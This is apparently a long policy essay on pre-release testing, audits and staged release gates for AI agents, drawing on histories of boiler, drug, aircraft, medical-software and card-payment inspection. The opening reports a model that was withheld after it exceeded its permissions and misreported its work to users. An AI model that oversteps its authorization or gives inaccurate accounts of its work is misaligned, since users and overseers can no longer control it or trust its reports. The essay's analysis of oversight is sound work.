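The strongest evidence that AI companies don't simply race to release came in September 2026, when OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping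 Prior Release* (2026).

The company also paused training of its most capable models after the agent incidents described earlier and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update.

Holding back GPT-6.1 put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage, because it went without its planned update for weeks while competing with Anthropic for business customers. If commercial pressure always determined release decisions, the company would have released the model with a warning in the small print.

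Safety and business interests largely favored the same decision, though, so it doesn't prove that safety outranked business. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work, so GPT-6.1 was a worse product as well as a riskier one. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a stock market listing until the following year. Another serious incident could have been very expensive. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

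A harder test would be a model that customers wanted and whose risks fell entirely on other people. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's stock market debut, which is also a reason for closer scrutiny, though the timing could easily be a coincidence. It would help to know whether OpenAI set the pass marks before it tested GPT-6.1 and applied the same ones to GPT-6.2.

### Separating pressure from other causes

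Short testing times alone can't show that a company gave in to pressure. Its tests may have become faster, its updates smaller or its staff more experienced. Better evidence would include:

- how much time the testers asked for, and how much they got;
- whether managers announced the launch date before the results arrived;
- whether testing times changed after a rival's announcement, and changed back when the rival was late;
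- how many faults found after release would have turned up in the tests that were cut.

Researchers could also borrow from the garage study by looking for a software equivalent of the fleet garage, such as a model that only a developer's own staff use. Developers don't compete for customers with these models, so if testing shrank for models on sale but stayed the same for similar internal ones, competition for customers would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because internal models can speed up research and so bring pressure of their own.

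Most of this evidence is in calendars, emails and meeting notes that outsiders never see. An auditor with access to a developer's governance records could collect it. A retailer could ask its vendor for two dates: the day it set the launch date and the day it received the final test results. If the vendor set the launch date first, the retailer should ask what test result would have changed that date.

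### Buyers and insurers

Buyers and insurers can counter the pressure to release an agent, because they might refuse to buy or insure it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defence. They also want government contracts to require developers of the most capable models to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks.

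If the retailer makes it a rule not to sign without the latest tool-call report, a vendor gains nothing from that customer by skipping the test to launch a month early. But buyers who ask only whether a certificate exists will encourage vendors to look for the most lenient auditor, just as car owners looked for the most lenient garage. The retailer should therefore also ask to see the test failures.

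Insurance can work similarly by putting a price on harm. If the premium rises when an agent gains email access without a new round of tests, the retailer has a reason to wait. For now, the retailer may not know whether it has any cover. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to grant or refuse these requests quickly.

An insurance exclusion can be useful if it makes a company realise it would have to pay for a failure itself. It is much less useful when the company would never have paid. A policy that covers only the retailer's legal fees and lost sales leaves customers to cover their own losses from a leak, so the retailer should check whether its policy compensates them. AIUC, which sells both insurance and certificates, has the conflicts of interest described earlier.

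### The retailer's launch calculation

Suppose the vendor offers the retailer a choice between launching the refund agent now and waiting a month for more testing. An earlier launch would earn the retailer $60,000. Wrong refunds could cost it up to $40,000, the monthly bound calculated from the 3,000 clean tests. The agent also has a 5% chance of leaking the details of 20,000 customers. A leak would cost $50 per customer, so the expected cost is $50,000.

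| | Retailer | Customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings from launching a month early | +$60,000 | $0 | +$60,000 |
| Wrong refunds, at the upper bound | −$40,000 | $0 | −$40,000 |
| Expected cost of a leak | $0 | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total | +$20,000 | −$50,000 | −$30,000 |

The retailer gains $20,000 by launching now, even on the most pessimistic estimate of wrong refunds that its tests allow. When everyone's gains and losses are counted, the launch loses $30,000. An honest manager who does the arithmetic correctly but considers only the company's own accounts will therefore reach the wrong answer.

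The total depends heavily on the estimates. If the agent made no wrong refunds, the early launch would produce an overall gain of $10,000 instead of a $30,000 loss. An economist might object that a wrong refund isn't lost, because somebody receives the money. Counting that person's gain would also bring the total to a $10,000 gain, though few people would want to count the profits of fraud. A 10% chance of a leak, however, would double the customers' expected cost and make the launch a bad idea under any of these assumptions.

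The retailer would no longer gain by launching early if it had to pay $20,000, or 40%, of the expected leak costs. If it paid a $50,000 premium for a policy that fully compensated customers, it would lose $30,000 by launching early, the same as the net loss for everyone combined.

Waiting a month helps only if the vendor uses the time to make leaks less likely. If it finds and closes half the ways the agent could leak data, customers save an expected $25,000 in every later month, or $300,000 over a year. If it redesigns the chat window instead, the retailer still gives up its earnings for the month, but the expected losses from leaks stay the same.

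The retailer could also launch a limited agent now, one that answers questions about delivery times and returns but has no access to orders, while its staff continue to handle refunds. If this agent earned even $25,000 of the $60,000, the retailer would do better than with the full launch, and customers would face almost none of the risk.

### A release gate for the refund agent

A release gate is a set of conditions, fixed in advance, that a version must meet before it reaches users. The retailer should write its conditions before it sees any test results, when it is least tempted to loosen them.

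| Condition | Pass mark | If the agent misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | The refund service rejects $201, and a second $150 refund on one order | No release |
| Wrong refunds | None in 3,000 different ordinary conversations | Fix the fault and test with 3,000 new conversations |
| Customer data | No disclosure in those conversations or in ten days of attacks | Release only without order lookup and email |
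| Valid claims refused | At most 2% | Staff review every refusal |
| Records and documents | Refunds match the payment ledger; the vendor has listed known faults | No release |

The retailer should record every test run, including abandoned ones, so that nobody can choose the best of ten.

One named person should be able to stop the release. At OpenAI the safety group advises and management decides, but the retailer can do better by giving the veto to somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. The person responsible for customers' privacy is a better choice than the finance director, who would naturally focus more on refunds than on leaks. Leaks harm customers, and nobody else involved in the decision represents them.

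A veto can also be used too freely, because its holder risks blame for a bad launch and gets little credit for a good one. When a release is delayed, customers wait longer for answers and the company loses money. To stop a release, the holder should therefore have to name the failed condition and state what evidence would satisfy it. The board could overrule the veto, but only in writing.

After the agent passes, the retailer should still release it in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides its safeguards in a similar way, with sealed environments during research, close monitoring during internal use and further protections for public release. The refund agent could follow a simpler plan:

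| Stage | Conversations a month | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Draft replies and refunds for staff to approve |
| 2 | 10,000 | Issue refunds of up to $50 itself |
| 3 | 50,000 | Issue refunds of up to $200 |
| 4 | 200,000 | The same, for all customers |

If the agent makes one wrong refund in 1,000 conversations, the second stage would produce about ten in a month, costing no more than $500. The retailer would almost certainly notice the problem if it checked the ledger, and it would have avoided up to $40,000 in losses from a full launch. But a small release can easily miss rare faults. A leak that happens once in 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 10,000, so a month without leaks at the second stage doesn't justify skipping the attack tests.

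The retailer should also decide beforehand which problems would send the agent back a stage. One disclosure of another customer's order might be enough, while a small rise in refused claims might only require an extra week. Without such a rule, the agent will tend to move to the next stage because the scheduled date has arrived.

Some releases will go ahead even though the agent did not meet a release condition, and occasionally that will be the right decision. If the agent wrongly refuses 2.4% of valid claims in the week before Christmas, customers may still be better off using it than waiting two days for a person. The retailer should record the unmet condition, the reason for the exception, who approved it, the temporary safeguard and the date the exception ends. Here, staff would review every refusal as the safeguard, and the exception might end on 15 January.

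The auditor should review these exceptions together, because each can look sensible alone. If eight of the last ten releases needed an exception, the company is setting its pass marks after the tests, regardless of its written policy.

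## How boilers, medicines and aircraft came to be inspected

Companies sold steam boilers, medicines and aircraft before anyone had settled how to inspect them. The histories of these products show who made the first checks, who paid for them and, less clearly, whether the checks reduced harm. Boilers are the closest precedent for AI agents because insurers inspected boilers for decades before engineers agreed on a national standard. Recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms, is a useful comparison because its safety rules came before commercial use.

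### Steamboats and the first federal inspectors

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion followed within a decade, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates that passengers and crew travelled about 50 million miles by steamboat on America's western rivers in 1825 and 1.6 billion in 1850. It also cites an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people nationwide between 1816 and 1848.

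Most steamboat explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. To save time, crews kept the fire burning while passengers boarded. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Engineers knew that low water was dangerous but not why, and many believed that water in the boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the hydrogen theory, but the separate edition of their report had a print run of only 500 copies, and confusion about the cause continued for years.

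Congress finally acted after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing at least 150 people. Its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law that July and was the first federal safety regulation. In 1852, Congress set up a very different system for passenger steamers.

| | 1838 Act | 1852 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inspector | A federal judge, when the owner applied | Two federal officials and a judge, with the Treasury's approval |
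| Who paid | The owner paid each inspector $5 per inspection | The owner paid customs a fixed yearly fee; inspectors drew a government salary |
| How often inspectors checked boilers | At least every six months | At least once a year |
| Test | The inspector's opinion that the boiler was "sound and fit for use" | For high-pressure boilers, water pressure at one and a half times the working limit |
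| Checks on the inspector | An oath, and no financial interest in making engines | Supervising inspectors, and fines or prison for false certificates |

The 1838 Act required boiler inspections twice as often as its successor, but it set no criteria for them. Langlois and colleagues say the inspections were often perfunctory when they weren't fraudulent, and that even a careful look at a boiler was nearly useless without a pressure test. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. That should have been a strong deterrent, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

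Under the 1852 Act, an inspector's income no longer depended on the owner's goodwill. The Gujarat experiment made a similar change for pollution auditors 160 years later. Customs officers also had to tell one another which boats and engineers had been turned down, which made it harder for an owner to try again in another port.

### What the 1852 Act achieved

Steamboats were becoming safer well before inspection was effective. Explosions averaged about 44 per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 9 in 1847–51 and 2 in 1853–60, based on yearly rates from Langlois and colleagues. The public would have had a different impression, because traffic grew so quickly that the number of explosions rose. The same figures imply four explosions in 1825 and 16 in 1850, although a journey in 1850 was about 88% less likely to involve one.

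To separate the effect of the laws from this trend, Langlois and colleagues compared explosion rates before and after each Act, allowing for the fleet's age and how crowded the boats were. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act. Their estimates for the 1852 Act imply about 65% fewer explosions per mile and about 83% fewer deaths than the earlier trend would have produced.

The estimates come from a first draft based on only 36 years of data. Better pumps, which could feed a boiler while the boat was docked, also spread in the years just before the Act, so they probably explain some of the improvement. The data end in 1860, five years before the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis in the worst such disaster in US history. Still, the contrast between the two Acts is good evidence that the test and the inspector's pay mattered more than the number of inspections.

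### Insurers inspect before there is a common standard

The federal Acts covered vessels but not factories. In 1866, a group of Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company to inspect and insure boilers. According to the company's own history, the reasoning was that inspections would make boilers safer, while insurance would encourage owners to accept inspections and guarantee their quality. AIUC's founders make much the same argument about AI agents.

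Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, from April 1869, reproduces one month of inspection figures from a boiler insurance company. The company insured boilers only once they were in good repair. Its inspectors examined 332 boilers that month and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. They condemned four boilers as beyond repair. The safety valves on 22 boilers carried too much weight, so they would have opened too late or not at all. One inspector tapped a corroded plate with a hammer and broke a hole through it.

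It also claimed that inspections required by state and city laws missed corrosion because they used only a water-pressure test. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the criticism is plausible because a thin plate can survive one test and fail after a few more months of rust. The pressure test was an improvement on a steamboat inspector's opinion, but it was not enough by itself.

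The common standard came much later. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates the insurer's own design standards to 1888 and their adoption by the boiler manufacturers' association to 1889. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its rules in 1915, 49 years after the insurer opened.

Boilers kept exploding throughout this period. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts 159 explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the following decade or so. By 1890 about 100,000 boilers were in service, and owners typically ran them at 80 pounds per square inch, up from 30 in 1850. The explosion totals don't show that insurers' inspections failed, because they include uninsured boilers. A fairer test would compare insured and uninsured boilers of the same age and type, though owners who bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

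### The boiler that passed inspection

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. Hartford Steam Boiler had inspected and insured the boiler since 1891. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an article in the insurer's own magazine, The Locomotive, reports that an inspector examined the inside on 28 December and pronounced the boiler perfectly safe. As far as the records show, the factory did not use the boiler again until the day before the explosion.

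The magazine blames a crack where two steel plates overlapped. Such a crack starts on the hidden surface between the plates, so an inspector can see it only once it has gone through the metal or reached a rivet hole. The insurer naturally preferred an explanation that cleared its inspector, but five boiler experts at the inquest, including two state inspectors, agreed that no known test could find such cracks. The district attorney found no evidence of a crime and held whoever devised that type of boiler morally responsible.

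Canavan's local history, *The Grover Disaster* (2018), instead blames overworking of the boiler. The company had added a fourth floor to the factory, and Canavan found no evidence that its engineers had considered whether a boiler meant for three floors could serve four. Both explanations could be true, since harder use could plausibly make a crack grow faster, but the inquest evidence for the crack is stronger.

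Massachusetts set up a five-person Board of Boiler Rules, whose first rules filled three pages. According to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), the state passed a law on operating and inspecting boilers in 1907, after ASME helped overcome manufacturers' complaints about "needless government interference".

Other states wrote their own rules, and manufacturers had to prove that they met each set. Brennan quotes a speaker who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps. In 1911 ASME formed a committee that included manufacturers, professors, a steel producer and an insurance engineer. Some manufacturers opposed the committee's pressure limits, and one Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The first edition of the code was 114 pages long. ASME says that 49 US states have since adopted parts of it into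 law.

Inspectors could still apply a common code differently. According to the National Board, seven chief inspectors founded a body in December 1919 to enforce the code and set uniform qualifications for inspectors. Insurers, which would have to pay for an explosion, kept much of the inspection work. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Century Jurisdiction* describes a system in which an insurer's inspection replaced the state's, but the state examined inspectors for competence and required reports within 21 days.

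California also allowed for cracks its inspectors couldn't see. It required older boilers with overlapping seams to have a larger safety factor, the margin between the pressure a boiler could withstand and the pressure its owner was allowed to use. The retailer could likewise lower the refund limit for any kind of request in which its testers can't reliably detect manipulation.

ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding, but its history contains no figures for comparison. Manufacturers also moved to better steel, welding and X-ray examination. The code almost certainly helped spread good designs, but nobody can credit it with all of the improvement in safety.

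### Medicines and the cost of waiting

Sulfa drugs, the first effective treatment for many bacterial infections, came into wide use in the United States in the mid-1930s. The law punished false labels but did not require companies to test a drug's safety before selling it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved one of these drugs, sulfanilamide, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had legal grounds to seize the product only because it was falsely labelled an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

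Under a 1938 Act, companies had to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The company ran and paid for the tests, and FDA staff reviewed the results. If the FDA did not object within a fixed period, usually 60 days, sales could begin.

The next major change followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the US market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of safety. The 1938 rule had worked reasonably well, although the company had given samples to American doctors. In 1962 Congress used the public alarm to add a different requirement, that companies prove in well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. It also ended approval by default.

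The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the effectiveness rule had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year in the decade or so before 1962 to about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. His model, based on past demand for medicines, predicted no such fall. He also found little sign that the drugs reaching patients had improved.

Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that many of the missing drugs would have been minor variations on existing ones. Companies might also have already made the easiest discoveries. A 1978 study by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested that idea by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. The number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell in both countries, but more steeply in the United States. Regulation therefore probably caused only part of the decline.

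The old system had also let through many ineffective products. After 1962, the FDA had outside experts review the drugs it had cleared on safety alone between 1938 and 1962. Of roughly 3,400 products, it eventually judged about 1,000 ineffective. A count of new drugs gives an ineffective product the same weight as a cure, so it overstates what patients lost.

Even so, Peltzman was right to count the harm done by delay. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and regulators spend two extra years checking for a fault that has a 5% chance of killing 10,000 people. If the check were certain to find the fault, it would save an expected 500 lives, but 2,000 people would die because of the delay. If the chance of the fault were 25%, the check would save an expected 2,500 lives, more than the delay would lose. Regulators still have a reason to wait too long in the first case, because newspapers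 can name the people a bad drug killed, but nobody can identify most of the people an earlier approval would have saved.

### Aircraft and the manufacturer's own inspectors

In 1926, when airlines were still small, Congress gave the federal government the job of certifying aircraft and licensing pilots. Much of the industry wanted this, because frequent crashes frightened customers away. But government engineers could not check every part of a modern airliner, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came to rely on manufacturers' employees for much of the work. These employees approve tests and documents on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries.

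The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, showed the danger of that arrangement. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

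In its final report of September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that competition with Airbus had pressured Boeing to keep to its schedule and limit costs. The committee concluded that Boeing had made faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS and had withheld crucial information from the FAA. It also found conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA.

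An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, so it was hard for anyone there to see the whole risk. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not understand the change. Relying on a report about an earlier version of an agent is a similar mistake. Indonesian investigators also found other causes of the Lion Air crash, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and weaknesses in the crew's response.

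Brundage and colleagues cite the mixed record of companies "grading their own homework" in other industries as a reason for independent audits of AI developers. The 737 MAX supports their argument, but the FAA had delegated work in similar ways for aircraft with excellent safety records, and manufacturers' engineers often know a design better than any outsider. Congress kept delegation in a 2020 reform law, but gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

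Flying became far safer under federal certification, but engines, navigation, pilot training and accident investigation improved over the same decades. So the long-term record is weak evidence of how much certification helped.

### Rules before sales in recombinant DNA research

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, fearing they might create dangerous microbes. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976. The first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, received US approval in 1982.

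The NIH guidelines matched precautions, which ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, to the estimated danger. Committees at each institution reviewed experiments, so the institutions did much of the checking and bore much of the cost. Institutions that received NIH money for such research had to comply, while private companies could choose whether to. From 1978 the NIH loosened the rules as experience suggested the early fears had been exaggerated.

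No known epidemic resulted from this research. The guidelines may have prevented one, or the experiments may never have been very dangerous. The absence of an epidemic fits both explanations, so it can't show how much harm the guidelines prevented.

It does show that a field can adopt rules early without stopping commercial development. But the biologists had advantages that agent vendors lack. They worked in a fairly small community, one public body funded much of their research, and few of them had products to sell. By contrast, thousands of companies were using agents before anyone had agreed how to audit them.

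### What four chosen cases cannot prove

Disasters leave behind inquiries, laws and books, while a product that had early checks and never hurt anyone leaves few records. This can make early checks look more effective than they are. Suppose 40 new technologies had early safety checks, 60 did not, and 10% of each group had a disaster. A historian who studied only the ten disasters would find six without early checks and four with them, and might conclude that checks help, even though they made no difference.

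The opposite mistake is also possible. If early checks prevented most disasters, a historian of disasters might notice only the checks that failed, such as those on the 737 MAX.

Timing also exaggerates the effect of reforms. Lawmakers tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whatever they do. In 1830, the worst year in the data of Langlois and colleagues, explosions killed 1.15 people per million person-miles. The rate fell by 94% in 1831, even though Congress passed no boiler safety law until 1838. If Congress had passed one in the winter of 1830–31, the law would have appeared to cause the drop.

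The worst disasters do not always bring change. ASME says that more than 1,500 people died on the *Sultana*, but the country was preoccupied with recovering from the Civil War and had little interest in a full investigation. The Brockton explosion led to a national code, though it killed far fewer people (58).

Even the death tolls are uncertain. Canavan says the *Sultana* explosion killed 500 people, while Hartford Steam Boiler says it killed over 1,800. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* says seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before that law passed. The rates in Langlois and colleagues' study imply only about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. The entry may include deaths on other waters, but a reader can't simply combine the two figures.

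Comparisons within one industry are more informative than comparisons between industries. The two steamboat Acts, passed 14 years apart, applied to the same kind of boat on the same rivers but differed in who paid the inspectors and what they tested. A study of technologies in general would need a list that was compiled without regard to how each one turned out and that included products few people remember, and none of these four cases came from such a list.

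## How medical software, card payments, cloud services and driverless cars came to be checked

Software often changes after customers start using it, whereas an inspected boiler stayed the same until it wore out or somebody altered it. The following cases are therefore closer to agents. In radiotherapy, card payments and cloud computing, customers relied on assurances that covered less than they thought. Driverless cars had a published safety standard before they carried many passengers, but their developers still weren't candid.

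### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, began selling it in late 1982 and installed 11 in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

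An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to block an unsafe beam. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and excluded any that remained. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification.

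In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and its software missed changes made in that time. The machine then stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, and showed that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to continue. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). The patient, who had been prescribed 180 rads, died five months later.

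The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault and said an overdose was impossible. According to the centre's physicist, they also said they knew of no other overdoses, although AECL had investigated an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the year before. Three weeks later the same fault killed a second patient. The physicist and the operator then reproduced the fault and found it appeared only when somebody edited the prescription quickly. Testers of a customer support agent could miss a similar fault if they always wait for a reply before sending another message, because customers send corrections while the agent is still working.

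AECL had already dismissed a report from a hospital in Yakima, Washington, with two pages of technical reasons. The hospital's staff believed the company partly because it claimed that recent modifications had improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. In January 1987 a second Yakima patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, because of a different bug. A counter that could not go above 255 rolled over to zero, and at zero the software skipped a check of the equipment's position.

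The best evidence about what prevented harm came from the older Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using it. A physicist there traced the failures to the same software error that had caused the Tyler overdoses. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent circuits kept the beam off. A refund service that rejects payments above $200 protects the retailer in the same way, whatever the model requests.

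### Later rules for medical software

The FDA had let AECL sell the Therac-25 after the company notified it that the machine was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. After the Tyler accidents, the agency demanded a correction plan, which went through five revisions. The main additions were hardware safeguards, including a circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse. The work took more than two years.

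An FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test data appeared to show that a software fix didn't work. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. When hospitals asked for a printed audit trail, AECL said the machine lacked the memory for one. It also refused to give them access to the source code. Leveson and Turner nevertheless credit users with finding the problems and forcing AECL to respond.

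The FDA later improved its reporting system and extended its guidelines to software. IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software published in 2006, requires manufacturers to classify software by the harm it could cause, document its development and assess the effects of changes. In 2024 the FDA issued final guidance that lets makers of AI-enabled devices get a plan for specified future changes approved in advance. An agent's auditor could approve changes in advance in the same way, using the list suggested earlier for the refund agent.

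These rules address AECL's missing records and test plans, but better documentation can't replace an independent safeguard. In the 2017 retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that manufacturers still use.

### Card payments: assessed, then breached

Visa, MasterCard and three other card companies once had separate security rules, which frustrated merchants that accepted several cards. In 2004 they issued a common standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and in 2006 they set up a council to maintain it. Large merchants must have an approved assessor validate their compliance, while smaller ones can certify themselves. The card companies enforce the rules and can fine a business or stop it from taking cards. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards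 Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the record of a 2009 hearing, compliance could cost the largest merchants $18 million a year.

Several companies suffered breaches soon after passing:

| Company | Passed | Intrusion | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannaford, a grocery chain | 28 February 2008 | Already under way | Malicious code on servers at every store |
| Heartland, a payment processor | April 2008 | May 2008, by its own account | Nearly 130 million card records |
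| RBS WorldPay, a payment processor | July 2008 | About three months later | More than $9.4 million withdrawn in 12 hours |
| Target, a retailer | September 2013 | 12 November 2013 | 40 million card numbers |

Each breach started the same argument over whether the standard was too weak, the assessor had done a poor job, or the company had let its security slip after the assessment.

Visa's chief risk officer blamed Heartland, saying that a lack of ongoing vigilance had left the company vulnerable (Dissent, 2009, *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland*). Heartland replied that nothing significant had changed in its system between April and May. Dissent's *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant* (2009) points out that Visa had not publicly explained how Heartland broke the rules. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, then restored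 it in May after a new assessment.

Heartland's chief executive, Bob Carr, later blamed the assessor, the security company Trustwave. He says in *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014), a Star Tribune investigation, that Trustwave's report contained "glaring errors" and overlooked an entire data centre. A former Trustwave assessor told the newspaper that he completed about one assessment a week, and that staff on $100,000 could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 by producing as many reports as possible. Trustwave had also passed RBS WorldPay and Target.

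Others thought Carr expected too much of an assessment. A critic quoted in SAP Blogs' *We all have lessons to learn from the Heartland data breach* (2009) compared his complaint to blaming a financial auditor for the hijacking of an armoured car. The critic thought the assessor only had to check that Heartland met the minimum standard, not judge its defences overall. Members of Congress saw this limitation as a fault in the standard. They argued that the standard encouraged companies to tick boxes and needed to require more frequent penetration tests.

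### Why the dispute was hard to settle

The council's director, Robert Russo, testified that the council had never found a breached company that was fully compliant at the time. This does not by itself support the standard, because investigators search a breached company for violations much more thoroughly than anyone searches other companies. Suppose the standard breaks down into 200 checks and a typical company passes each one 99% of the time, independently. The chance of passing all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Investigators would therefore find a violation at about 87% of companies, including those that nobody had attacked. To support the standard, the council would have to show that breached companies broke more rules, or more important ones, than similar companies without breaches.

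Hannaford's case is evidence that lapses after an assessment don't explain every breach. The day before it received its certificate, the company learned that criminals were using its customers' card numbers, so either the assessor missed something or the standard didn't require anyone to look for it. Heartland's assessor plainly made an error in leaving out a data centre, but Carr himself doubted that a correct assessment would have stopped the breach.

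Failures in Target's daily operations were a large part of the reason for its data breach. Intruders got in with a supplier's login details. Target's security systems detected them, but its staff took no action until law enforcement called a month later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*. By November 2014 the breach had cost Target $248 million before insurance.

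The Star Tribune's list of failures doesn't prove that Trustwave was worse than other assessors. Trustwave was the largest assessor, so it would have had more breached clients even if its work was average, and most of its thousands of audits were followed by no known problem. A fair comparison would need the breach rate among each assessor's clients, but Visa and MasterCard kept the lists of merchants and their assessors secret. Agent certifiers could make such comparisons possible by publishing how many of the agents they certified later had serious incidents, with the date of each certificate.

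The introduction of chip cards by UK banks offers better evidence of reduced harm. Figures cited at the hearing show that losses on transactions in the UK fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, after the change. A thief could no longer easily use a copied magnetic stripe in a British shop. But counterfeit fraud against British customers rose 46% between 2006 and 2007, because criminals used the copies in countries without chip technology. If an agent vendor secures refunds but not store credit, fraud could similarly move to store credit.

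### SAS 70 and its replacement

When a company hires a payroll bureau, the company's auditor needs to know whether the bureau's figures are reliable. From 1992, American auditors used a standard called SAS 70 to assess such services. As companies moved data to outside providers, the providers began advertising SAS 70 "certification" as a sign of good security.

Pierce Atwood's *New Audit Standards for Privacy and Data Security Controls* explains that SAS 70 covered controls affecting the customer's financial statements, and that many people wrongly thought it covered more. A provider could therefore have an accurate SAS 70 report on billing while protecting customers' files poorly. The AICPA said it had never intended SAS 70 reports as a certification, according to Mondaq's *The Death of SAS70, the Birth of SSAE16 Standards*.

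Jay Heiser of the research firm Gartner also objected that cloud companies paid for the assessors' reports on them. DevX's *How Cloud Computing Security Resembles the Financial Meltdown* likens this to bond issuers paying rating agencies. Heiser advised customers to read the assessor's report and check what it covers.

The AICPA replaced SAS 70 with separate reports in 2010 and 2011. SOC 1 kept SAS 70's focus on financial reporting, and SOC 2 covered security, privacy and related matters. Accounting Today's *AICPA Offers Guidance on Next Generation of SAS 70* says the AICPA created SOC 2 in response to the growth of cloud computing and data outsourcing. Buyers gained a report on the subject they needed covered, with published criteria, and could tell from its name that it wasn't about financial reporting.

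Vendors still pay the auditor and decide which system the report covers, and buyers can still accept a report without reading it. The AICPA hoped to transfer SAS 70's brand recognition to the new reports. This recognition helped SOC 2 spread but may have encouraged people to treat the report as another badge. A later note to Zeltser's *Cloud Security Beyond SAS 70* refers to "the reality of the SOC 2 checkbox". It is hard to tell whether the change made breaches rarer, because attacks, cloud services and security tools were also changing.

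### Driverless cars and the duty to report

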